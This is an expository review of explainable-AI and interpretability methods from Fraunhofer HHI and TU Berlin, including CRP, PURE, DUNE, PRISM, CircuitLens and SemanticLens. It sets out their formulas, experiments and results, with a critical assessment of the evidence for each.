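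Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The network became less confident but did not depend on those channels to recognise the safe. In a picture of a man in swimming trunks, switching off the channels for bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence in "swimming trunks", so bare skin was an essential cue there.

They also looked for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers, so deleting it would damage legitimate predictions.

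A larger test measured how many channels a prediction depends on. For 250 images that VGG-16 classified confidently, the researchers switched off the 512 channels of a late layer in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. Removing the top 14 cut confidence by 85%, and removing the top 20 cut it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels, confidence stayed high until only a handful remained. This is good evidence that the scores identify channels the network needs. It doesn't show that relevance identifies them better than activation would, because the test compared the ranking only with its reverse.

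One experiment in the journal version comes close to activation patching. A network trained to classify skin lesions had learned to use the coloured plasters in some photographs. The researchers copied the activations at the plaster's position in one picture into 160 pictures without a plaster. The score for ordinary moles rose more than any other, and in some cases the diagnosis changed. Replacing the plaster's activations with those of bare skin in 25 pictures lowered the same score. However, they copied every channel at that position, so the experiment shows that the plaster affects the diagnosis but not that any one channel is responsible.

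The journal version also reports a user study from September 2022 that compared CRP with LRP and three other common heatmap methods. The researchers trained two classifiers on images with a thick black border. One learned to rely on the border, and cropping it out lowered the score for the correct class by 31.2% on average. The other hardly used it, with an average drop of 0.3%. The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them 14 explanations from one method. For each explanation, participants had to say whether the border had affected the prediction, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

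| Method | Correct answers | Participants' confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

People who saw LRP heatmaps did little better than guessing, although they found them the clearest. This is an awkward result for the group's best-known method and a good reason to go beyond it. CRP's lead is large, but the comparison was not quite even. Participants shown CRP saw heatmaps for four channels, with example images and a short text label for each. Another AI system suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought necessary. The labels may account for part of CRP's advantage, and the study didn't test CRP without them. Participants also knew in advance which cue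 to look for, which real users often don't.

### One channel, one concept

All these experiments assume that each channel encodes exactly one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption "for simplicity" and admit that it will not generally hold, since several channels may encode the same concept or express one only in combination. They cite earlier work that found few polysemantic units in networks trained on ImageNet, but one of their own channels is polysemantic, responding to both cars and coarse textures. They also note that a set of example images may show only one of such a channel's meanings.

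The formula does not depend on the assumption, because a condition can include several channels at once. But someone must then decide which channels to group, and similar activations are not a reliable guide. Four channels in one network responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys received negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were reversed. Merging these channels would have hidden the difference that the network used to tell the two objects apart.

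At TU Berlin, Chormai, Herrmann, Müller and Montavon dropped the assumption in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (December 2022). The paper treats a concept as a direction, or a group of directions, in a layer's activation space. A direction can mix many neurons, so the method has to find directions that matter to the prediction.

It does so by adding a "virtual layer", which rotates the activations into new coordinates and then back again. The second rotation undoes the first, so the network's output doesn't change, but LRP can now assign relevance to the new coordinates. The relevance of a group of directions $U_k$ is

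$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c), \qquad c_j = R_j / a_j$$

where $a$ holds the activations and $c$ the relevance per unit of activation. In the small network, $a$ is (3, 2) and $c$ is (2, −1). A direction that weights A and B equally gets a relevance of 2.5, and the direction at right angles to it gets 1.5. The total is still 4, as it would be for any rotation, so conservation doesn't help to choose between rotations.

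Chormai and colleagues proposed two ways of choosing directions. One, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the directions with the highest average relevance over a set of images. It resembles principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, but it ignores variation that the network doesn't use. The PRCA directions are the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]$. In the single example above, the best direction is almost exactly neuron A, so rotation raises the relevance only from 6 to 6.03. Rotation helps more when a network spreads a concept over several neurons.

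Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into several groups of directions. It optimises each group to be highly relevant on at least some images, and it favours an even split of relevance between groups so that one group can't absorb everything. For a picture that a network classified as "basketball", DRSA with four groups produced separate heatmaps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

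Chormai and colleagues compared methods by deleting patches of an image in order of relevance and tracking the network's output. A faster drop gives a lower score, which is better. In one version of VGG-16, explanations restricted to PRCA's single best direction scored 5.36, against 7.67 for the single most relevant channel, which is the kind of unit CRP uses. PRCA also beat the most relevant channel in the other five combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, though for the scene classifier ResNet18 the gap was smaller than the error bars. In the test with four groups, DRSA scored 2.81 on the same VGG-16, against 3.36 for groups of whole channels that an existing tool had matched to labelled concepts. The results suggest that directions are often a better unit than channels.

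For DRSA, the researchers had to learn a separate set of directions for each class and choose the number of groups in advance. DRSA can recover a concept that is spread over several neurons, but its directions are at right angles to one another, so it can't find every concept when there are more concepts than neurons, as in superposition. The HHI team continued to work with neurons, and later split the ambiguous ones with a method called PURE.

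### Who came first

OpenAI's circuits work on vision models came two years before CRP, and others had studied single neurons even earlier. CRP's bibliography includes a 2009 paper from the University of Montreal on finding the inputs that most strongly activate a unit, and a 2015 paper reporting that object detectors emerge in networks trained to recognise scenes.

Achtibat and colleagues cite the OpenAI circuits articles, Olah's 2017 and 2018 papers on visualising features, and a 2021 study of neurons that respond to the same idea in photographs, drawings and text. They use this research mainly as evidence that single neurons often stand for things people can recognise, which CRP assumes. They also quote the 2017 paper's statement that researchers have "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and present relevance maximisation as a response. CRP's starting point therefore came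 partly from the people who later built mechanistic interpretability.

They do claim priority for one part of the idea. As far as they know, the possibility of explaining a single prediction through a network's internal parts first appeared in the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, the Berlin group's mathematical foundation for LRP, published in a journal in 2017. They trace the masking step to a brief discussion in a 2018 overview by Montavon, Samek and Müller. But they also say that Olah and his co-authors gave an "informal proof-of-concept" in 2018 that already combined internal interactions with heatmaps for individual concepts. They object that it relied on a linear approximation between the hidden layer and the input, and that it chose its example images by activation.

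The dates therefore support a narrower claim than that the group was first. By mid-2022, before most mechanistic research had reached academic conferences, the group was interpreting hidden neurons with a method that adds a single factor to its own LRP formula. Achtibat and colleagues called this approach "glocal" explainable AI, a blend of "global" and "local". It is therefore hard to argue that the group merely relabeled its work. The claim of continuity holds for the calculation, but less well for the interest in what neurons mean, which others had pursued for years.

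When Fraunhofer HHI (2023) publicized the journal article in October 2023, it said that CRP looked at the whole prediction process, from input to output, "for the first time", although the article credits Olah's earlier demonstration. The announcement does not use the word "mechanistic". In it, Lapuschkin called CRP "the next step in AI explainability" and said the team was excited to apply it to large language models like ChatGPT. The published experiments had used only convolutional networks, on images and heart recordings, so the team first needed a reliable way to pass relevance through a transformer.

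## Splitting neurons that respond to several things

Concept relevance propagation treats each neuron as one concept, although one channel in its own experiments responded to both cars and coarse textures. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), also from Fraunhofer HHI, splits such a neuron into several "virtual" neurons, each meant to respond to only one thing. Mechanistic researchers were working on the same problem with sparse autoencoders, and within two years the HHI team was studying sparse features too.

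### Sorting a neuron's images by their causes

PURE assumes that a network recognises different things by different routes. If a neuron fires for both shaggy dogs and mazes, fur detectors in the layer below probably drive it for the dogs and line detectors for the mazes. LRP shows which route produced the neuron's activation, which can't be determined from the activation alone.

The researchers first collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly. For each image they start a backward pass at that neuron and stop one layer down, which gives a list with one number for every neuron in the lower layer:

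$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

$A_k$ is the activation of the neuron under study, $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and the fraction is the gradient of $A_k$ with respect to $A_i$. When one layer feeds directly into the next, the expression is again the contribution $a_i w_{ik}$ from LRP's basic rule.

They then group the 100 lists with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final centre represents one virtual neuron. To find out which virtual neuron a new image activates, they compute the image's list and find the nearest centre.

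An older method, published by Laura O'Mahony and colleagues in 2023, clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer instead. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 for fur, 0.5 for parallel lines and 0 for aeroplanes, and the only other neuron in its layer copies the aeroplane input.

| Image | Fur | Lines | Aeroplane | Activations of the two neurons | Contributions to the first neuron |
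|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Dog with an aeroplane overhead | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Maze | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |

The first neuron has an activation of 4 for all three images. Clustering by activations groups one dog with the maze, while clustering by contributions keeps the two dogs together. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so clustering by activations rarely fails this badly, but irrelevant objects in a picture distort it in the same way. One real neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its images had very different activations because some also contained boats or aeroplanes.

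Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, image classifiers with 34, 50 and 101 layers trained on ImageNet. To judge the clusters, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured the distances between crops using CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers that are close together when the images are similar. A good split gives small distances within a cluster and large distances between clusters. PURE separated the images better than clustering by activations did in all three networks, with two to five clusters. It came close to clustering with DINOv2, another image model, which compares the crops directly and served as a near-ideal reference.

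One neuron in ResNet-50 fired for both printed letters and orcas, and another fired for both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. But only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons gained much from splitting. Increasing the number of clusters often brought the clusters closer together, which suggests that most neurons in this layer have one main meaning.

One weakness of PURE is that k-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and neurons with three meanings split badly into two. PURE also went wrong for some neurons when many of their top images came from a single class, such as lacewings. Those images formed one tight cluster, and all the other images went into the second.

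CLIP is also an imperfect measure. One neuron apparently detected triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, although the network seemed to treat them as the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues leave open whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to an observer or things the model treats as different. They did not test the clusters on people.

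They call each pattern of contributions a "circuit", which is a loose use of the word because the pattern covers a single step between two layers. They didn't switch off the lower-layer neurons in a cluster to see whether the neuron being split stopped responding to the corresponding images. The experiments show that the patterns sort images well, but not that each pattern carries out a separate function.

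### Clustering compared with learned features

PURE leaves the network as it is and sorts each neuron's examples separately, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns new units for a whole layer. If a network spreads the concept "dog" over ten neurons, an autoencoder can gather it into one feature, while PURE would find a "dog" cluster in each of the ten without connecting them. PURE also looks only at a neuron's strongest activations, so it misses any meaning that activates the neuron only weakly.

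Autoencoders take far more computation to prepare than PURE. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one autoencoder at one point in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, takes about 500 million tokens. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. PURE needs no training, only a partial backward pass for each of a neuron's 100 images. Once someone has published an autoencoder, however, other researchers can use it with little more computation than running the model takes.

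An autoencoder also only approximates the layer. For Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the published autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features may also differ from the ones the network uses. In a test that Shi and colleagues describe, the data contained two true features, yet a dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. Autoencoders can also suffer from absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs that a more specific feature already covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not fire on "snake" because a snake feature already implies the S.

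Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and TU Darmstadt, compared the two approaches directly in *DUNE*. They objected that PURE's virtual neurons are labels for groups of images, so researchers can't switch one off or turn it up. DUNE clusters contributions much as PURE does, but then splits the neuron's incoming weights between real subunits. In the invented example, the fur subunit would take the weight of 2 and the line subunit the weight of 0.5. An input that matters about equally to all the clusters has its weight shared among them. The subunits always add up to the original neuron's sum, so the network's output stays the same.

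They tested DUNE on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. In the table below, coherence measures how similar the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly are to one another. Predictability measures how well a single named concept predicts the unit's activation on new images. Reconstruction is the share of the layer's variance that the units recover, and accuracy is the model's score at classifying images after the replacement. All figures are percentages.

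| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Reconstruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 84.3 |

Splitting each neuron's weights at random gave much worse results, so the gain doesn't come just from having more units. DUNE's units were also more consistent when the researchers repeated the procedure on the same data. Their similarity between runs was 92%, compared with 87% for the archetypal autoencoder (which is designed to be stable), 65% for the transcoder, and 13% for the basic autoencoder.

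The subunits were also useful for editing. When the researchers tried to remove an object such as a cake from a model's description of a photograph, DUNE's best setting removed the object in 69% of cases and kept 56% of the other objects. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 38.9, compared with 31.9 for the best autoencoder and 22.9 for the original neurons.

These results support clustering by contributions, but DUNE is a different method from PURE, and its advantage shrank on language models. In a layer of Gemma 3 270M, some autoencoders and transcoders beat DUNE on three of the four measures of interpretability. Rankings also varied in another layer and another model. DUNE took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor for a single layer of the vision model, though Bağcı and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it. Its subunits are active on almost every input, so researchers can't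 explain an output by listing a few active units, as they can with sparse features.

### Describing the other field's features

In language models, the Berlin researchers began to study sparse features as well as neurons. They first examined the descriptions people attach to these units. The usual way to produce a description, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is to give a large language model the texts that activate a unit most strongly and ask what those texts have in common.

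Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed four tests of such descriptions. The team, from Fraunhofer HHI, used a second language model as the judge:

- Clarity: the judge writes new texts from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: the judge marks which natural texts contain the described concept, and the researchers check whether the feature is more active on them than on the others.
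- Purity: the same ratings show whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness: the researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and the judge counts how often the concept appears.

Clarity and responsiveness both come from comparing pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. If the text with the concept has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, the score is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8. For faithfulness, suppose the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature set to zero and in 28% at the most effective setting. The score is then the increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.18/0.9 = 0.2.

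A description can pass one test and fail another. One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". Natural texts that activated the feature contained that word, so responsiveness and purity were high, but new texts about belts did not activate it, so clarity was low.

Puri and colleagues applied the tests to 1,000 randomly chosen units of each kind from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using descriptions they generated themselves. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

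| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The sparse features were purer than neurons but harder to describe precisely, and the larger autoencoder scored lower on every test. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits concepts so finely that the describing model cannot easily describe them. The difference in faithfulness is harder to interpret, because the researchers multiplied neurons' existing activations but set sparse features to multiples of their highest recorded value. They also didn't check whether the altered model still wrote sensible text.

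A description can also fail because the unit has several meanings and the describing model reports only one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each unit five descriptions. Kopf and Eberle, of TU Berlin, worked on it with members of Höhne's lab. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the texts into five clusters with k-means. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. If the five descriptions are very similar, the unit probably has one meaning. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes a related score by splitting a neuron's examples into two groups and measuring how far apart they are.

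OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. To test the descriptions more widely, Kopf and colleagues generated texts from each description and measured how often those texts activated the unit more strongly than control texts did. A score of 0.5 is chance. They compared PRISM with two methods that give a single description.

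| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best-of-five column, but choosing the best of five attempts raises the score even when the descriptions are wrong. In one of their checks, they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the single-description method. The correct descriptions scored well above that, at 0.85, so PRISM does find real meanings in these neurons. PRISM had no advantage on sparse features. They tested agreement with human judgement only by having one co-author label the clusters of six units.

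Researchers elsewhere have also sorted a neuron's examples by meaning. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) proposes clustering them to check the units of sparse autoencoders, and *NeuronScope* (2026) clusters the different meanings that trigger a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. All these methods group similar texts, which may not be the same as grouping texts that the model handles in the same way.

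### Reading transcoder features from weights and circuits

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, Fraunhofer HHI, October 2025) returned to sorting by cause. It introduced two methods, WeightLens and CircuitLens. Both use transcoders, because these make it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. An active transcoder feature adds its decoder vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. A feature in a later layer reads the stream by multiplying it with its own encoder vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues took the resulting formula from Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, who published it in 2024. The direct contribution of feature $i'$ in layer $l'$ to feature $i$ in a later layer $l$,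 at token $t$, is

$$a^{(l',i')}[t]\,\left(f_{dec}^{(l',i')} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l,i)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $f_{dec}$ is its decoder vector and $f_{enc}$ is the later feature's encoder vector. If the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (2, 0.5), the bracket equals 2 + 1 = 3. An activation of 4 then contributes 12, and an activation of 1 contributes 3. The activation changes with the input, but the bracket depends only on the weights.

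This has the same form as the contribution $a_i w_{ij}$ in LRP, with the bracket in place of the weight. With sparse autoencoders, the path from one feature to the next runs through the MLP's own non-linear functions, so the connection changes with the input. Attention and normalisation also affect paths between transcoder features, and Anthropic researchers refined the formula to hold both fixed at their values for the given input.

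WeightLens uses only the bracket, so it needs neither a large collection of texts nor a language model to write descriptions. It works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers as candidate triggers. It does the same with the decoder vector to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output.
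2. It finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and adds their triggers to the list of candidates.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The researchers identify outliers by their z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The threshold in the first step is 4 for GPT-2 Small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For connections between features, it is 3.

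One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the later steps matter. It activates on the word "all", but its strongest direct matches in the vocabulary were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it. The word "all" activates it through a feature in layer 18 that responds to "All", "all" and "ALL".

The check in the third step also rejects some genuine triggers. A feature that fires on plotting commands in computer code had a strong connection to an earlier feature for words such as "plots", but did not fire on those words on their own. WeightLens therefore kept only an unrelated trigger, "receptor". It produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For features that don't depend on context, the descriptions generally matched or beat the usual ones on clarity and responsiveness, but had lower purity.

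CircuitLens handles features that depend on context. For each feature, it samples 100 texts from the whole range of activations, giving extra weight to the rare strong ones. For each text, it lists the earlier transcoder features and attention heads that contributed unusually strongly to the activation. It scores the transcoder features with the formula above and records how far back each head attended. It then drops components that appear in only a few texts.

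CircuitLens compares two texts by the overlap between their lists, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of components for the two texts. If one text activates the feature through components p, q and r, and another through q, r and s, they share two of four components and have a similarity of 0.5. A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups texts that have enough close neighbours and leaves isolated ones out as noise. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

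Before a language model describes each cluster, CircuitLens hides every word that neither activated the feature nor contributed to it through attention. This helped explain a feature in layer 12 whose activating words had no obvious common theme. The contributing words showed that it fired on things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former". CircuitLens can also record which output words a feature promotes. One feature in layer 21 fired on the word "on" and mainly promoted phrases such as "the basis of".

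The researchers examined four layers of Gemma-2-2B and found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Transcoder features may therefore have several meanings too, although researchers built transcoders partly to avoid this. But the counts may be too high, because the clustering sometimes separates variants of a single circuit, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge.

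On the FADE tests, CircuitLens produced far fewer descriptions with extremely low clarity than the methods based only on activations. It worked best with 2.3 billion tokens of data, but its descriptions from 24 million tokens were still competitive. Faithfulness was low for every method, which the researchers attribute partly to redundancy between transcoder features. The main comparison doesn't include a version without clustering, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from clustering and how much from hiding irrelevant words.

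CircuitLens is also slow to apply to a whole model. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 transcoder features each, so covering all of them at that rate would take roughly 3,400 hours.

### Borrowed units and a familiar kind of clustering

The Berlin researchers studied sparse features that others had made. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used transcoders from Dunefsky's team, Google DeepMind and the developers of a later variant. Kopf and colleagues used autoencoders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The contribution formula in CircuitLens also came from mechanistic interpretability. By 2025 the group was therefore studying new objects from outside its own work, which favours the view that two lines of research met, rather than that one line continued or only changed its label.

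Berlin researchers were already using this kind of clustering in 2019, when SpRAy grouped heatmaps to find a model's different reasons for the same prediction. PURE groups patterns of relevance to find the different reasons a neuron fires, and CircuitLens does this for a transcoder feature. Lapuschkin and Samek co-wrote all three papers. The methods and shared authors make the continuity easy to see, but the researchers don't claim it in these papers. Dreyer and colleagues do not cite SpRAy, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not cite PURE, comparing their clustering with Kopf's instead.

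The two fields also did not settle on sparse features as their common unit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues still use neurons as their example of something hard to interpret, while Arora and colleagues, who work on circuits, found that circuits made of individual neurons can be sparse too.

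## SemanticLens and the audit of whole models

CRP and PURE help a person understand a few neurons at a time, which is too slow for inspecting a whole network. ResNet50v2, a common image classifier, has 2,048 neurons in its last feature layer alone. In January 2025 Dreyer, Jim Berend and five colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI released SemanticLens, which gives every neuron an entry in a searchable database. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version that August as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025).

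The CRP article, published in the same journal two years earlier, did not have "mechanistic" in its title. The SemanticLens preprint describes explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as two fields and states that automatically explaining and validating components at scale is not yet possible. Whether the new title is accurate depends on how much a neuron's database entry reveals about the computation.

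### From neurons to searchable vectors

SemanticLens relies on a second network, called a foundation model, to interpret the first. The usual choice is a version of CLIP, because it gives a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" similar vectors. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each neuron, the researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly, usually 30 for ImageNet. They use CRP to find the part of each image that the neuron responded to and crop away the rest.
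2. They pass the crops through the foundation model and average the resulting vectors. The average, $\vartheta_k$, represents neuron $k$.
3. They use CRP again to calculate how much relevance each neuron receives in a given prediction.

Relevance therefore links neurons to predictions but is not used to choose the example images. Achtibat and colleagues had shown that the images that activate a neuron most can differ from those in which the network relies on it, so a neuron's vector may not describe its main use.

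To search for a concept, the researchers turn a word or picture into a vector $\vartheta_{probe}$ and score every neuron:

$$a_k = s(\vartheta_{probe}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for an empty text prompt. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty prompt, its score is 0.08. Labelling reverses the search by giving each neuron the best-scoring entry from a prepared list, or no label if every score is too low.

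The researchers searched ResNet50v2 for "person" and found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which could be a fairness problem. When they labelled the last layer, they matched 146 neurons to "dog" but found none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, a gap that more training images might fill.

Neurons from different networks can share the same space, so the researchers can also compare models. For each neuron in one network, they find the most similar neuron in the other and average these similarities. An older ResNet50 had a neuron for mop-like textures that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer, had a neuron specific to the dog.

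### Measuring how interpretable a neuron is

The vectors also give numerical measures of how easy a neuron is to understand. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's $n$ example images, with $v_i$ the vector of image $i$:

$$I_{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(v_i, v_j)$$

For polysemanticity, a clustering method splits the examples into two groups, and the researchers add up the vectors in each group to get $g_1$ and $g_2$. Redundancy describes a set of $m$ neurons and averages each one's similarity to its closest match:

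$$I_{poly} = 1 - s(g_1, g_2), \qquad I_{red} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k} \max_{j \neq k} s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Suppose a neuron has three example images with vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so clarity is 1/3. The clustering puts the first two images together. The group sums (2, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so polysemanticity is 1. If the same three vectors belonged to three neurons, the first two would match each other perfectly and the third would match nothing, giving a redundancy of 2/3.

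A network with high redundancy may still need all of its neurons. The researchers point out that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes look alike, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them very differently.

The measures responded to changes in training. When the researchers penalised a ResNet34 for having many strong activations, clarity rose from 45.0% to 60.2%, polysemanticity fell from 91.5% to 67.0% and redundancy fell from 84.4% to 44.8%. Most other networks improved too, although redundancy rose slightly in one version of VGG-13.

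The researchers ran studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the measures against human judgement. The correlations between the computed scores and people's ratings were above 0.74. The researchers kept 218 of 306 sets of responses, discarding those that looked like guesswork. In the similarity study they also removed participants whose confidence did not fall as the images became more alike, which may have raised the agreement. The studies tested whether people see a common theme in a neuron's images, not what the network does with the neuron.

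### Auditing oxen and melanomas

For an audit, someone lists the concepts a model should use and those it should not. The researchers' list for the ImageNet class "ox" included curved horns and a wide muzzle as valid concepts, and palm trees and carts as spurious ones. They scored each neuron on its best match among the valid concepts and its best match among the spurious ones, then used CRP to find which neurons mattered for the prediction. ResNet50v2 relied partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training photographs show farmers with working oxen.

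They tested this with artificial pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox. They measured the AUC, the probability that a real ox picture gets a higher "ox" score than an artificial one. With one spurious concept at a time, the AUC stayed above 0.98, so the network still separated the two kinds of picture well. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of those pictures.

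The researchers then audited 26 ImageNet classes and found that the network used spurious or background concepts in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This result depends on the lists of valid concepts, most of which had about 15 entries, because a neuron for a legitimate feature missing from its class's list would also fail to match.

The medical example uses the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images. The researchers trained a VGG-16 network to separate melanoma from all other diagnoses, and used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to label the 512 neurons in its last feature layer. For comparison they took the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to spot possible melanomas:

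| Letter | What doctors look for | Example of a concept in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | Asymmetric lesion |
| B | Border | Ragged border |
| C | Colour | Blue-white veil |
| D | Diameter | Large lesion |
| E | Evolving | Crusty surface |

Some of the network's neurons matched the ABCDE rule, including ones for blue-white veils and irregular streaks. But "evolving" means that a mole changes over time, which a single photograph can't show, so a crusty surface is only a stand-in for that change. Diameter is hard to judge in an image resized to 224 by 224 pixels unless the image includes a scale, and the audit counts rulers and scale bars as spurious. Finding neurons for A, B or C doesn't show that the network combines these signs as a doctor would.

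The audit was more useful for finding faults. Neuron 272 responded to red skin, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 403 to measurement scales. CRP showed that red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. The test set contained no melanomas with red skin or plasters, so if the training images were similar, these cues would have looked like reliable signs of a non-melanoma.

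The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they deleted the 40 neurons with spurious labels. In the other, they removed the affected images and retrained the network with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers added the artefacts to clean test images, only the retrained network became much less sensitive to them. The network with deleted neurons still lost over 20% of its accuracy on non-melanoma images with a red tint.

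That loss is also unexpected, because if red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should make the network more likely to classify a non-melanoma correctly. The tint covered the whole picture, including the lesion, so it may not reproduce what neuron 272 detects. Either way, the labelled neurons did not explain how the network responded to redness.

### The aircraft analogy

The comparison between neurons and Airbus parts holds only if researchers can document neurons as thoroughly as engineers document parts. In *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, a talk about SemanticLens, Samek said this is possible for engineered systems because people build them step by step, they are modular, and each component has a specific and well-understood function.

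Neural networks are not designed to have these properties. An engineer knows what a wheel is for because someone designed it, whereas a SemanticLens label is an inference from 30 pictures. The label describes what activates the neuron, but not how the layers below detect that pattern or what the layers above do with the result. In a network with 146 "dog" neurons, the label also doesn't distinguish one neuron's role from another's.

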